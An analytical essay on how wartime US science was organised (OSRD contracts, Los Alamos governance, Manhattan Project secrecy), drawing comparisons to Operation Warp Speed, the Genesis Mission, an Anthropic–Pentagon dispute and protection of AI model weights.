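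Organisations in the radar programme shared information freely. The scientists had expected to give manufacturers a working model to copy, but few companies had the experience to build one. So the companies sent engineers to MIT to learn about each device and draw up the plans, and later some of these engineers stayed with a project throughout. The MIT laboratory also hosted a British liaison officer and ran a branch in Britain. By 1945 the armed services had bought over $3 billion worth of radar, well above the cost of the bomb project.

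Radar was in one respect an easier problem than the bomb, because scientists understood the basic physics before the war and the British supplied the most important component. The laboratory could improve one design after another, so we can infer little from its success about how a similar laboratory would do when nobody knows whether the device can work.

The proximity fuze, a narrower project, used radio detection to explode a shell at a set distance from its target, so that gunners could bring down an aircraft or a V-1 flying bomb without hitting it. The NDRC gave the fuze its own section, Section T, outside the ordinary divisions. A new Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University led the research. Section T's contracts came to $26.4 million, compared with $18.1 million for the fission section. Johns Hopkins held only $10.8 million of OSRD contracts in total, which suggests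 that other contractors did much of the fuze work. Gross and Sampat rank the fuze among OSRD's most important contributions to the fighting.

Here central direction meant a small group with one device to deliver. American and British scientists exchanged ideas about the device from 1940, but the NDRC let its own divisions share only the information their work required. Some scientists sat on more than one division, which must have helped. Still, OSRD compartmentalised information under civilian control, as Groves did under military control.

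Penicillin needed much less direction and money from OSRD. Scientists at Oxford had purified the drug but could not make enough of it, and in 1941 one of them, Howard Florey, came to America for help. The Committee on Medical Research backed two approaches. Chemists tried to synthesise penicillin, while drug companies and a Department of Agriculture laboratory tried to grow far more of it from mould.

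For the natural drug, the committee acted mainly as a broker. It called meetings with Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, passed information between them and negotiated waivers from competition law so that they could cooperate. The firms paid for their own work. They let the committee organise the clinical trials, and it gave hospitals free penicillin in return for detailed reports on each case. It received more than 10,000 reports. No single company could easily have collected that evidence, and one that did might not have shared it.

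The War Production Board took over when the drug had to go into mass production. It supplied materials, expertise and some of the money, and recruited twenty firms. Monthly output rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to 117.5 billion in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion a year later. At about a million units per patient, that was enough to treat 425 patients a month at the start and some 650,000 by the end. Gross and Sampat also write that there was enough for Allied troops and civilians by 1943, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

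The synthetic project failed during the war, although scientists had promised results within months. It may have slowed the natural one, because firms hesitated to build large fermentation plants that a synthetic drug could make worthless. Parallel approaches have this drawback whenever private companies must invest in one of them. Groves could ignore it because the government paid for all of his factories.

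Trade secrets limited what OSRD could share. In the search for malaria drugs, its contractors tested over 14,000 compounds in animals. Many of the compounds came from firms that wanted to protect their discoveries, so the organisers let firms submit them in confidence. Bush wanted wider disclosure, and the two sides argued about it throughout the war. Civilian scientists in the medical programme also tested treatments on prisoners and people in institutions, in ways nobody would permit today, and peer review did not prevent these trials.

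Gross and Sampat argue from such cases that OSRD concentrated research when the parts depended on one another, as in radar, and spread it out when people could work separately, as in the search for malaria drugs. This is a sensible rule, and it explains why OSRD could run a laboratory of 4,000 people and a loose network of drug companies at the same time. But they chose their cases to illustrate how the agency worked, and mostly from its famous programmes. We would also need to examine its obscure failures to know how often it judged correctly.

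### Where the money went

Gross and Sampat built a database of OSRD's contracts from its records in the National Archives. The research produced nearly 8,000 inventions, 3,000 patents, 2,500 scientific articles and more than 10,000 technical reports. With $536 million spread over some 2,500 contracts, the average contract was worth a little over $200,000. (In a later summary for a London School of Economics blog, Gross and Sampat put the number of contracts at over 2,200.)

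The average is misleading because the money went to very few places. MIT received 23 per cent of it, and the California Institute of Technology, which developed rockets, received 17 per cent. The ten largest industrial contractors received 12.5 per cent. Ten states received 94 per cent of the NDRC's spending and 89 per cent of the medical committee's, and Massachusetts received nearly a third of the NDRC's spending. OSRD's leaders expected criticism for this but went ahead because they did not think they had time to build up new laboratories elsewhere.

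That choice seems to have shaped the country's economic geography. In *America, Jump-started* (2020), Gross and Sampat used data on all the inventions OSRD funded to track the places and technologies it had supported. They found that the wartime money helped create local clusters of high-technology invention, with more new companies and jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the fields OSRD had funded.

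A study like this has to separate the effect of the money from OSRD's habit of sending it to places that already had good laboratories, since some of those places would have prospered anyway. Thriving industries after the war also don't show that OSRD chose the quickest way to make radar. The evidence on wartime performance is mostly insiders' testimony and the results themselves. OSRD achieved those results with an almost unlimited budget and scientists whose friends and relatives were at the front, and nobody tried its contracts without those advantages.

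### Covid-19 and the limits of the model

Bush himself was wary of carrying OSRD's methods into peacetime. *Science, The Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report to the president, argued for public funding of basic research, with scientists free to follow their curiosity. OSRD had instead funded applied work on problems the military needed solved because, as Conant put it, the basic knowledge already at hand "had to be turned to good account".

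Gross and Sampat therefore recommend the model mainly for crises. Economists usually ask whether private companies will do enough research without government help. Gross and Sampat argue that speed matters so much in a crisis that it can be right to pay for duplicate projects and to build factories before a design works, because spending too much is a smaller mistake than spending too little. This reasoning assumes that delay is the main danger.

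Gross and Sampat's main modern test case is the Covid-19 pandemic. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme that began in May 2020, borrowed openly from the Manhattan Project. Officials backed several vaccines at once and paid for factories before the trials had finished, and it worked. But Gross and Sampat point out that there was no equivalent for treatments, diagnostic tests, contact tracing or safety in schools. Researchers crowded into some questions and neglected others, and nobody was responsible for sorting good evidence from bad in the many early papers. They believe that an agency like OSRD could have set priorities across all these problems.

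The gaps were real, but it is harder to show that a central agency would have filled them. OSRD's main customer was the military, which could order soldiers to use what the scientists produced. General MacArthur more or less did so with atabrine, a malaria drug that his men disliked. No official in 2020 could have given such an order to every school and hospital in the country. Gross and Sampat accept much of this. They add that American politics was more divided in 2020 and that research is now more spread out. OSRD chose among hundreds of capable firms and dozens of universities, while a successor would have to choose among thousands of firms and nearly 300 research universities. They think climate change would be harder still, because it needs global cooperation and private companies would have to adopt most of the solutions.

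### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's order on AI for science, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but little in the mission's organisation resembles the project Groves ran.

Groves had one product to deliver and the authority to deliver it. The order divides the leadership of Genesis between the Secretary of Energy, who runs the mission inside his department, and the president's science adviser, who provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Those agencies keep their own budgets. The order required the Secretary to list at least twenty scientific challenges. By July 2026 there were 33, on subjects from weapon components to old telescope data, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Darío Gil, the under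 secretary who directs the mission, wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026), he and the heads of two national laboratories decline to judge the mission by any single moonshot.

The order also came with no new money. Many of its instructions apply only "subject to available appropriations", and it does not mention priority ratings for scarce supplies.

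Confusion over the budget has made the mission look more like a crash programme than it is. Skinner (2026) reported that 278 projects would share up to $5 billion, or about $18 million each. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), however, the $5 billion is the combined commitment of more than fifteen agencies, and includes datasets and research facilities as well as awards. The 278 projects came from a single Energy Department call worth $293 million, an average of about $1 million each. Most must be getting less, because one nuclear energy project accounts for $60 million over three years. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announced twelve larger awards worth $159 million and gave a first-year total of 297 projects.

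The Genesis Mission's project awards are much closer to OSRD's approach. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists universities as leading 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. Small teams get nine months, not much longer than a typical OSRD contract. The order left patent policy to the Secretary of Energy, and MeriTalk reports that teams usually keep their inventions while the government gets the right to use them. These are roughly the terms of OSRD's long-form patent clause.

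Genesis is slower than OSRD was, however. Bush's committee could review a proposal in a week and let work begin on the strength of a letter. The Energy Department opened its call in March 2026, as FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams* reported, and hoped that teams would start by 1 July. It announced the winners on 22 July and still had to negotiate the awards. It had more than 5,000 proposals to read, and a peacetime department has to give all of them a fair hearing, whereas OSRD picked the laboratories it wanted.

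Bush could also count on funding. In November 2026, Gil said the Genesis Mission was "limited by funding", according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both houses of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered at most about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Industry had pledged $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to AI models. The same month, Gil disputed claims that his office had diverted other research funds to the mission, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

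Genesis also has little bearing on who should control the development of advanced AI. Its scientists use AI to study fusion, enzymes and microchips. Technology companies are partners and suppliers, and the order gives the Secretary of Energy no authority over the models they build for themselves.

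## The case for a laboratory run by its scientists

OSRD told its contractors what to investigate and left the method to them. In early 1943 the physicists whom J. Robert Oppenheimer was recruiting wanted the same freedom at Los Alamos, although the Army owned the site, paid for the work and would receive the bomb. An officer can break a familiar task into parts and tell each person about only one part. The physicists thought this would fail with the atomic bomb, because nobody yet knew what most of the problems would be. A chemist might need a result in physics that no officer would have thought to send him.

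David Hawkins, a philosopher from the University of California, joined the staff in May 1943 and later wrote the Manhattan District's history of the laboratory. He explained that physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers had to work together on problems they often could not anticipate, and finish by the time the factories had made enough material for a bomb. He thought this required decentralisation and mutual confidence, and therefore free communication inside the laboratory. Many of the recruits had done other war research and were sure that restricting information within a laboratory did harm.

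### How Los Alamos got its constitution

Leslie Groves wanted the scientists to serve as Army officers, and Oppenheimer at first agreed. Seidel describes how that plan failed in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*. On 30 January 1943 Oppenheimer met four physicists at the Biltmore Hotel in New York to discuss recruitment. Two of them, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, were working on radar at MIT. Bacher asked who would have final authority over the new laboratory, and it took some time to get an answer. When he learned the scientists would take commissions, he recalled, "we were horrified".

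Rabi and Bacher expected military control to cause friction and damage morale. They were more worried that a superior officer could settle a scientific dispute for the whole laboratory by giving an order. A civilian who thinks his superior has chosen the wrong design can keep arguing or resign, but an officer has to carry out the order. Bacher and his Cornell colleague Hans Bethe had both worked with Army officers on radar and thought a military regime would be too inflexible for this work.

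The physicists had a strong bargaining position. Oppenheimer warned James Conant that if the Army refused their conditions, the laboratory would lose the men from MIT and perhaps many others who had agreed to come. Even after the Army gave way, Oppenheimer got only 15 of the 33 physicists he had set out to recruit.

On 25 February, Groves and Conant (1943) set out a compromise in *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*. (The Los Alamos Historical Society's *Secret Letters* describes a copy dated two days earlier.) At first the laboratory would be strictly civilian, under a contract much like OSRD's. Once it began large-scale work with dangerous materials, no earlier than January 1944, commissioned officers would make up the scientific staff, although no civilian would have to accept a commission. Bacher agreed to lead experimental physics and submitted a resignation effective the day the laboratory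 became military. Rabi stayed at MIT and came to Los Alamos as a consultant.

The Army never carried out the second half of the plan. According to Hawkins, the difficulties it had expected from a civilian laboratory did not appear. Soldiers and naval officers worked there in growing numbers, but civilian scientists still helped develop and assemble the bombs, though there were accidents. Groves and Conant had predicted that this stage would need military discipline, but the physicists were right that it did not.

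The letter made Oppenheimer responsible for the scientific work and for secrecy among the civilians and their families. A separate commanding officer looked after the soldiers, the housing and the fence, and supplied the guards that Oppenheimer's secrecy rules required. Both men answered to Groves, and neither commanded the other. Hawkins thought Oppenheimer's control of security policy was very important because it meant that no officer on the site could decide what scientists told each other. It also meant that Groves knew whom to hold responsible for a leak.

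The University of California employed the laboratory's staff and bought its supplies, at first under a letter of intent from OSRD and then under a War Department contract. Suppliers delivered to an office in Los Angeles so that nobody could work out the laboratory's purpose from its orders. Security rules kept university officials out of discussions of technical and administrative policy, so they handled only legal and contractual business. The scientists' independence therefore depended on Oppenheimer's agreement with Groves, and the university could have done little to defend that independence.

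### The board, the colloquium and the fence

The Army accepted open discussion inside the laboratory in return for much tighter control around it. The need for that control was one reason for choosing such a remote site. For about a year and a half, the staff could not travel outside a limited area or have contact with acquaintances elsewhere, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. From December 1943, Army censors in Santa Fe also checked their mail. Many of the staff had asked for official censorship after Groves investigated rumours that somebody was already opening their letters and could not confirm them.

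Oppenheimer ran the laboratory with a Governing Board made up of its main administrators and the heads of its scientific divisions. The board heard the latest nuclear measurements and used them to set specifications for the people designing the weapon and purifying the metal. Seidel, in *Here's your damned organization chart*, says that Oppenheimer meant the board to advise him, but that it gradually began to make policy. A larger Coordinating Council, which included the leaders of individual research groups, mostly exchanged information and opinions.

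Self-government also required many meetings about housing. For the first eight months the board spent perhaps two thirds of its time on non-technical matters, and it once considered a request for a single pickup truck. Hawkins judged that leaving administration to scientists made the laboratory more united but less efficient. The scientists also needed outside approval for some decisions. They proposed a salary scale in June 1943 and waited until February 1944 for it to be approved.

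The laboratory's scientific work began with a long conference in April 1943. Oppenheimer (1943), in *Oppenheimer's Invitation to Fermi*, explained that earlier work had been so compartmentalised that everyone would gain much from a thorough discussion. Groves sent a review committee, whose members joined the meetings and approved Oppenheimer's security policy. The committee also recommended that Los Alamos take on ordnance engineering and plutonium purification, which helped turn a planned laboratory of about a hundred scientists into a much larger organisation.

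In May, at Bethe's suggestion, the board established a weekly colloquium and put the physicist Edward Teller in charge. Only staff with a scientific degree or equivalent training could attend. Those who attended regularly would get a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Groves thought this a major security hazard, and his concern was reasonable, since Soviet spies did work at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer replied that scientists who understood the project would also understand why they had to keep it secret.

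Groves allowed the colloquium for the sake of morale and unity but banned discussion of work at other laboratories and of production schedules. Speakers sometimes left out figures too. Hawkins, a sympathetic insider, admitted that the colloquium was the hardest of the laboratory's meetings to justify on narrow technical grounds. He valued it more for maintaining a sense of common responsibility than for passing on information.

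Edward Condon, the deputy director, thought the laboratory still had too little freedom. He had directed research at the Westinghouse Research Laboratories and had management experience that most of the physicists lacked. On 26 April 1943 he resigned, telling Oppenheimer that compartmentalisation meant working "with three hands tied behind your back". According to Seidel, Condon thought the security rules would prevent proper contact with the other sites with which Los Alamos had to coordinate its work.

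The rules were tight. For example, approved representatives could exchange chemical and metallurgical findings with Chicago but could not discuss the design of the production reactors. Condon did not object to war work itself. He went on to lead the theoretical section of Ernest Lawrence's laboratory from August 1943, according to the summary of his oral history, AIP's *Edward Condon*. Oppenheimer never found a deputy to replace him.

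### The summer of 1944

The laboratory's worst crisis came when the staff found that plutonium from a reactor contained too much plutonium-240 for a gun-type bomb. Two unpromising pieces of research helped them understand the problem.

A plutonium gun had to bring its two pieces together before a stray neutron set off the reaction. At first the scientists worried mainly about impurities, because plutonium gives off particles that knock neutrons out of light elements, and they planned to make the metal extremely pure. In the summer of 1943 they heard that the French physicist Frédéric Joliot had detected neutrons that seemed to come from polonium itself. They doubted the report, but the Governing Board decided to investigate every question about spontaneous neutron emission, and the laboratory began developing more sensitive neutron counters.

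Meanwhile, other physicists were studying whether a bomb could use uranium hydride, a compound of uranium and hydrogen. To calculate how much they would need, they measured how uranium-235 responded to slow neutrons. The results led them to expect that a nucleus would sometimes absorb a neutron without splitting. A plutonium-239 nucleus that did this would become plutonium-240, and the longer the plutonium stayed in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it would contain. When the first reactor-made samples arrived in 1944, the scientists already had reason to look for plutonium-240, and they confirmed that it split spontaneously at a high rate.

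The hydride bomb came to nothing, and a manager with a strict timetable might have stopped that work earlier. Hawkins thought Los Alamos had no better example than this work of how research and development depended on each other. The laboratory would probably have found the problem of spontaneous fission in plutonium anyway, because Emilio Segrè's group had been measuring spontaneous fission since before it moved there. But from the hydride research, the staff learned where the extra neutrons came from and that heavier irradiation at Hanford would make the problem worse.

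They considered separating out the plutonium-240, but this would have required another huge plant, which could not have been ready in time, so they were left with implosion. In the autumn of 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann had proposed using much larger explosive charges, and the physicists realised that these would compress the solid metal. The Governing Board voted on 28 October to strengthen the implosion programme. Even so, it gained priority only slowly, because the ordnance engineers had organised their work around guns. By the spring of 1944 photographs showed jets of metal shooting ahead of the collapsing mass, though some people in the laboratory hoped these were an optical illusion.

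The scientists had seen the value of implosion nine months before the crisis, but governing themselves had not led them to reorganise. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in two weeks once the gun had failed. He took implosion away from the Ordnance Division under William Parsons, a Navy captain, and split it between two new divisions. Bacher's G Division studied how the metal behaved as it collapsed, and George Kistiakowsky's X Division developed the explosives. Gosling dates the change to July and Hawkins to August.

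Scientific freedom probably made this upheaval easier. Most of the senior people already knew one another's problems from the board and the colloquium, and they could accept a new assignment without waiting for clearance to hear about it. Hawkins also credited the laboratory's morale, its techniques and its reserve of trained people. But the failure of the plutonium gun also freed many of the chemists and physicists working on it for other jobs, because implosion could tolerate less pure plutonium.

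The laboratory also relied on the Army's chain of command and its deadlines. Staff recruited civilian scientists and technically trained soldiers from the Manhattan Project's other sites. According to Gosling, Groves had promised General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945. Plutonium was due from Hanford, and it would have been useless for a weapon without implosion. The laboratory used these dates to decide which interesting problems to leave alone. Ord suggests that strict timetabling and a willingness to spend money explain why such different bombs were ready within days of each other.

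The laboratory's internal management also became stricter. Oppenheimer replaced the overloaded Governing Board with separate administrative and technical boards. The technical board soon stopped meeting, and specialised committees took over its work. In March 1945 a small group called the Cowpuncher Committee began to "ride herd on" implosion, tracking experiments, workshop time and deliveries, and reporting twice a month. In April the laboratory froze the design and left alternative versions to a group of rocket scientists at the California Institute of Technology.

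Scientists still ran most of this organisation. Samuel Allison, a physicist from Chicago, chaired the Cowpuncher Committee, and Bacher and Kistiakowsky sat on it. But by 1945 Los Alamos looked much less like the university department that some of its recruits had hoped for. The scientists' early freedom helped them identify the problem, and tighter organisation later helped them finish on time. We can't say how much each contributed, because the Army never ran a similar laboratory with the scientists in uniform for comparison.

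In *Critical Assembly*, a technical history of the laboratory, Hoddeson and colleagues (1993) also found a mixture of traditions. They argue that scientists, engineers and soldiers created a new approach to large-scale research, with teams from several disciplines working towards one fixed goal. Under wartime deadlines, the scientists added engineering techniques to their usual methods and relied heavily on trial and error. The implosion work fits this description well, because the staff had to build and test explosive charges before they fully understood how the metal would behave.

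### How much depended on Oppenheimer?

Oppenheimer was an unlikely director, as the historian of science Steven Shapin noted in the Harvard Gazette's *Closer look at father of atomic bomb* (2023). Shapin also stressed that the time pressure and the resources were enormous. Yet many who worked at Los Alamos attributed its success to Oppenheimer's personality.

Thorpe and Shapin (2000), in *Who was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, examined that testimony using the German sociologist Max Weber's idea of charismatic authority. People obey a charismatic leader because they believe he has exceptional personal gifts, whereas in an ordinary bureaucracy they obey whoever holds the office. Weber saw charisma as opposed to bureaucratic routine (*The Lessons of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Issues in Science and Technology), so a complex technical laboratory seems an odd place to find it.

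Thorpe and Shapin argue that charisma was useful because the formal rules were unclear. People at Los Alamos disagreed about who had authority, who could talk to whom and how to divide the work. Oppenheimer could vouch for an open and collegial way of running the laboratory, and he eventually came to embody it. On this account, his charisma, and so his authority, came partly from the way his colleagues treated him.

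This explains why Oppenheimer's colleagues trusted him, since the Groves–Conant letter put him in charge but gave them no reason to. But testimony from participants is weak evidence that his leadership made the bomb come sooner. People who have shared an intense and successful project tend to think well of its leader, and Hawkins, who also praised him, had worked in his administration. If Thorpe and Shapin are right, anybody copying Los Alamos would also need a director whom both the scientists and the general trusted, and could not secure that trust by contract.

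### The Chicago scientists and DuPont

The physicists at Chicago wanted similar control over the reactors at Hanford. Many thought they should direct the construction of the water-cooled reactor because they had designed it. They saw DuPont's engineers as newcomers who had to learn nuclear physics from them and then slowed the job with excessive caution. Groves gave the design and construction to DuPont anyway and left the scientists to advise the company and check its drawings.

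In September 1944, xenon built up in the first reactor and shut it down. The company had cautiously included spare tubes, and loading them with uranium got the reactor running again. Rebuilding a reactor that lacked them might have taken many months.

The engineers had left that margin as a general precaution, without foreseeing the xenon. Physicists had to explain what had happened. One of them was John Wheeler of Princeton, who was attached to DuPont and had worried beforehand that a fission product might absorb neutrons. The company's success therefore owed something to having a physicist close to its designers, as well as to its experience of building plants.

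A margin like this works when more of the same thing can fix an unexpected problem, as when DuPont could load more uranium. The plutonium gun at Los Alamos already had to fire at about 3,000 feet per second, near the upper limit for standard guns. No reasonable allowance for error would have made it fast enough, so the laboratory had to find a different design. The scientists' case for governing their own work is stronger in that situation than it was at Hanford, where the chain reaction already worked and the remaining task was to build a large, reliable plant.

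### AI developers and the Defense Department

Rabi and Bacher bargained over how scientists would work, and the compromise they won gave the laboratory no say in how the Army would use the bomb. A recent dispute between an AI developer and the US Defense Department, by contrast, was about how the department could use the developer's technology.

In July 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By February 2026 it was insisting that Anthropic allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February because he wanted to keep two restrictions, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete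 Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Defence officials argued that a private supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Amodei answered that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, and that the law had not kept up with what AI could do for surveillance. His point about weapons resembles the physicists' case in 1943, since the people who build a system may know its faults better than the officers who want to use it. Los Alamos offers less support for his point about surveillance, because expertise in building AI does not give a company a special right to decide how a government may watch its citizens, though it can still refuse to sell.

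Anthropic was also in a weaker bargaining position than the physicists. Oppenheimer could tell Conant that if the Army lost Rabi and Bacher, it might lose many of their colleagues too. In Anthropic's case, the Defense Department had other suppliers, and within hours of Hegseth's announcement OpenAI said it had reached an agreement to put its models on the department's classified networks.

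## The case for strict secrecy

Leslie Groves let the scientists at Los Alamos hold their weekly colloquium, but he wanted everybody else on the project to know everything they needed to do their jobs and nothing else. He called this rule, known as compartmentalisation, "the very heart of security". In a passage reproduced in *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US government's National Counterintelligence Center, he argued that it protected the project well enough and made people more efficient because they had to "stick to their knitting". He thought the project existed to make one product, not to satisfy scientists' curiosity.

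His first reason rests on the assumption that some information will get out. The project hired people of almost every background and scattered them across the country, so its leaders assumed that Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union would learn of it sooner or later. But they could make sure that few people knew much about it. A machinist who knows about only one valve can't reveal anything else about the project, whether he is a spy or merely talks too much in a bar.

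Officials feared that Germany would speed up its own work if it learned of the American project, and they wanted the first bombs to come as a surprise. Groves went further and said the United States should keep as much knowledge as possible from all other nations, as Shapin (2021) recounts in *Loose Talk*, his review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*. Wellerstein thinks those nations must have included Britain, whose scientists were working on the project.

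The evidence that Groves's rule improved efficiency is mainly his own word, and many of the scientists were sure that it slowed them down. Still, the physicist James Franck, one of the rule's critics, conceded in September 1945 that the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and "had to be", although he thought the drawbacks were serious.

### From laboratories to factories

Before Groves, the NDRC and OSRD already followed the rule to match Army and Navy practice, but mostly in research. The Army extended it to almost everything the project did. Engineers split up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one person saw much of the whole. Firms that took equipment orders had to make an item in one place and assemble it in another. Plant managers spread their orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that nobody could easily work out what the materials were for.

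In March 1942, President Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush that the work required "absolute secrecy". According to Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, officials came to read this as an instruction to hide even the fact that a secret project existed.

Inside each plant, managers organised people into small teams as far as possible and forbade them to inspect or discuss other teams' work. Sites could exchange information only under written agreements. The one that Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer drew up for Chicago and Los Alamos in June 1943 let the two laboratories share a finding only if it would help the work at both. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Anyone who needed information the agreement didn't cover had to ask Groves or the district engineer. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between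 sites without Groves's permission.

Badges showed how much a person was allowed to know. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*, construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges. Senior scientists wore white ones and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1 per cent of the project's employees knew this before Hiroshima. At the workforce's peak, that would have been about 1,250 people.

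| Person | What he or she would usually have known | What the rules kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operator at an Oak Ridge plant | How to do the job | What the plant made, and what other sites did |
| Section head at Chicago | The goal, and the laboratory's own work on reactors and plutonium | The design of the bomb, and the timetable at Los Alamos |
| Group leader at Los Alamos | The goal, and most of the problems in designing the bomb | The design of the production reactors, and their schedules |

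Officials gave operators at the electromagnetic plant a plausible but false account of the process and its product, and warned them that they were hearing it only to help them do their jobs. This deception made it harder to explain why the operators should keep quiet. Security officers could not tell them what they were protecting, so they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front.

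A group leader at Los Alamos, by contrast, could have told a foreign government a great deal. Compartmentalisation gave little protection against a spy in that position, and Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security force caught no spies at Los Alamos.

### Code names, newspapers and surveillance

Project officials used code names for places, materials and people. Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94, and Arthur Compton was A. H. Comas. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and the District's staff checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for anything that might reveal the project or draw attention to it.

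Checking newspapers after they had gone on sale was of limited use, so in February 1943 Bush proposed bringing atomic energy under the voluntary code that American editors already followed. Groves and the head of Army intelligence, General George Strong, feared that this would do more harm than good, but gave way because the Office of Censorship insisted that nothing else would work. On 28 June its director asked every editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons or a list of elements that included uranium, plutonium, hafnium and ytterbium. Groves's hesitation is understandable, since the request revealed to thousands of journalists which subjects mattered.

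The District let newspapers near Oak Ridge and Hanford run local stories about the sites as long as they did not explain the sites' purpose or connect them with one another. Thousands of people lived nearby, and the Army's land purchases had led to court cases, so a total lack of news would have looked stranger than a few local stories. Los Alamos was remote enough for officials to try to keep it out of the press altogether.

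Editors mostly complied, but information still got out. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist described a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and Tennessee papers quoted an official as saying that a weapon being made at Oak Ridge might end the war. The Office of Censorship had both stories withdrawn before they spread widely. It had less control over Congress. Not long before Hiroshima, a congressman discussing an appropriations bill remarked on the importance of Hanford, and a newspaper reprinted the remark from the *Congressional Record* without comment. In a memoir passage excerpted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, Groves wrote that he suspected the paper of doing this to show him the gaps in his censorship.

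The District also watched its own people. Undercover agents worked in its offices, laboratories and plants, while others followed suspects, posing as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers. Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had bodyguards almost all the time. Compton's was a former Chicago policeman who passed as his assistant. Another team followed Niels Bohr, who travelled as "Nicholas Baker". The team reported that Bohr and his son were extremely absent-minded, and that an agent had saved them from a car as they wandered across a junction.

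Groves wanted to control this force himself. At first it depended on Army intelligence, where Major John Lansdale ran a half-hidden group. His contacts in each region reported directly to him instead of to their own commanding generals. When the Army decided to hand domestic counter-intelligence to its regional commands from January 1944, Groves moved Lansdale's unit into the Manhattan District. The District eventually had eleven branch intelligence offices, from New York to Pasadena.

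*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the volume on intelligence and security by the District's own historians. From September 1943 agents investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information, most of them apparently accidental. An employee who had talked usually got a reprimand, a reminder of the Espionage Act and a warning not to do it again. When a series of sermons in the South mentioned uranium-235, agents traced the references to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. They also investigated about 200 cases of suspected sabotage and traced none to the enemy.

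These figures support Groves's assumption that people would talk. They are weaker evidence that compartmentalisation limited the damage, because we would need to know what the people who talked could have revealed without it. It seems clear, at least, that compartmentalisation limited what plant workers could reveal, since those who did not know what the plant made could not tell anyone else.

### Clearing people the Army distrusted

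The project needed some of the scientists who worried its security officers. Groves recalled that every security decision, including those on clearances, had to serve the goal of finishing the bomb, and that speed mattered most.

Bush had acted on this view before the Army took over. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Compton because he had signed petitions that it considered too radical. Bush overruled the Navy. He argued in a letter that the press had speculated so much about fission that the subject could not be kept as secret as he would like, so it might be safer to bring scientists of doubtful reliability into the project, sworn to secrecy and watched, than to leave them outside it. If a bomb began to look close, he was inclined to take in "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject. Wellerstein reads the letter as treating secrecy as a way of controlling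 people.

Oppenheimer was a harder case. During the 1930s he had given money to causes that the Communist Party supported, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former members. When he became director of Los Alamos, he had only an interim clearance from OSRD. In June 1943 Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who was investigating suspected Soviet spying at Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Pash suggested replacing him or training a possible successor, but actually recommended warning him and giving him bodyguards who would also monitor him. He thought Oppenheimer would cooperate to protect his own future and reputation.

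Groves read the original evidence himself instead of relying on his officers' conclusions. On 20 July he ordered them to clear Oppenheimer without delay, "irrespective of the information which you have". Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* (2025), another excerpt from the memoir, quotes the order and includes Groves's explanation that he thought Oppenheimer's potential value outweighed any risk. Eleven years later, at the hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty, Groves testified that his security officers had reported that they "could not and would not clear him" (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

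In August 1943 Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend had acted as a go-between for Soviet representatives at Berkeley, but he refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to. The friend, a professor of French literature named Haakon Chevalier, probably never passed on any secrets. Groves kept Oppenheimer in his post.

Groves's decision to clear Oppenheimer served the project well, and a strict clearance board would have kept him from directing Los Alamos. But the decision also exposed a weakness in the security system. The project made exceptions for scientists with rare skills, who needed to know the most, and could most easily enforce its rules on workers it could replace, who knew the least.

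### Protecting weights and methods at AI developers

Some people now want frontier AI developers to adopt similar measures. Developers mainly need to protect their model weights and their training methods, which require different kinds of protection.

Shapin describes how American officials disagreed after 1945 over whether the secret of the bomb lay in facts that someone could write down, in practical skill, or in the material itself. Some preferred to control uranium, because thousands of tons of ore are harder to hide and pass on than plans.

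Model weights resemble both the plans and the uranium. They are very expensive to produce, as enriched uranium was, but a thief can copy them, and the developer may not notice because it still has the original. The developer can protect the weights by keeping few copies and limiting which people and machines can reach them, without stopping its researchers from talking to each other.

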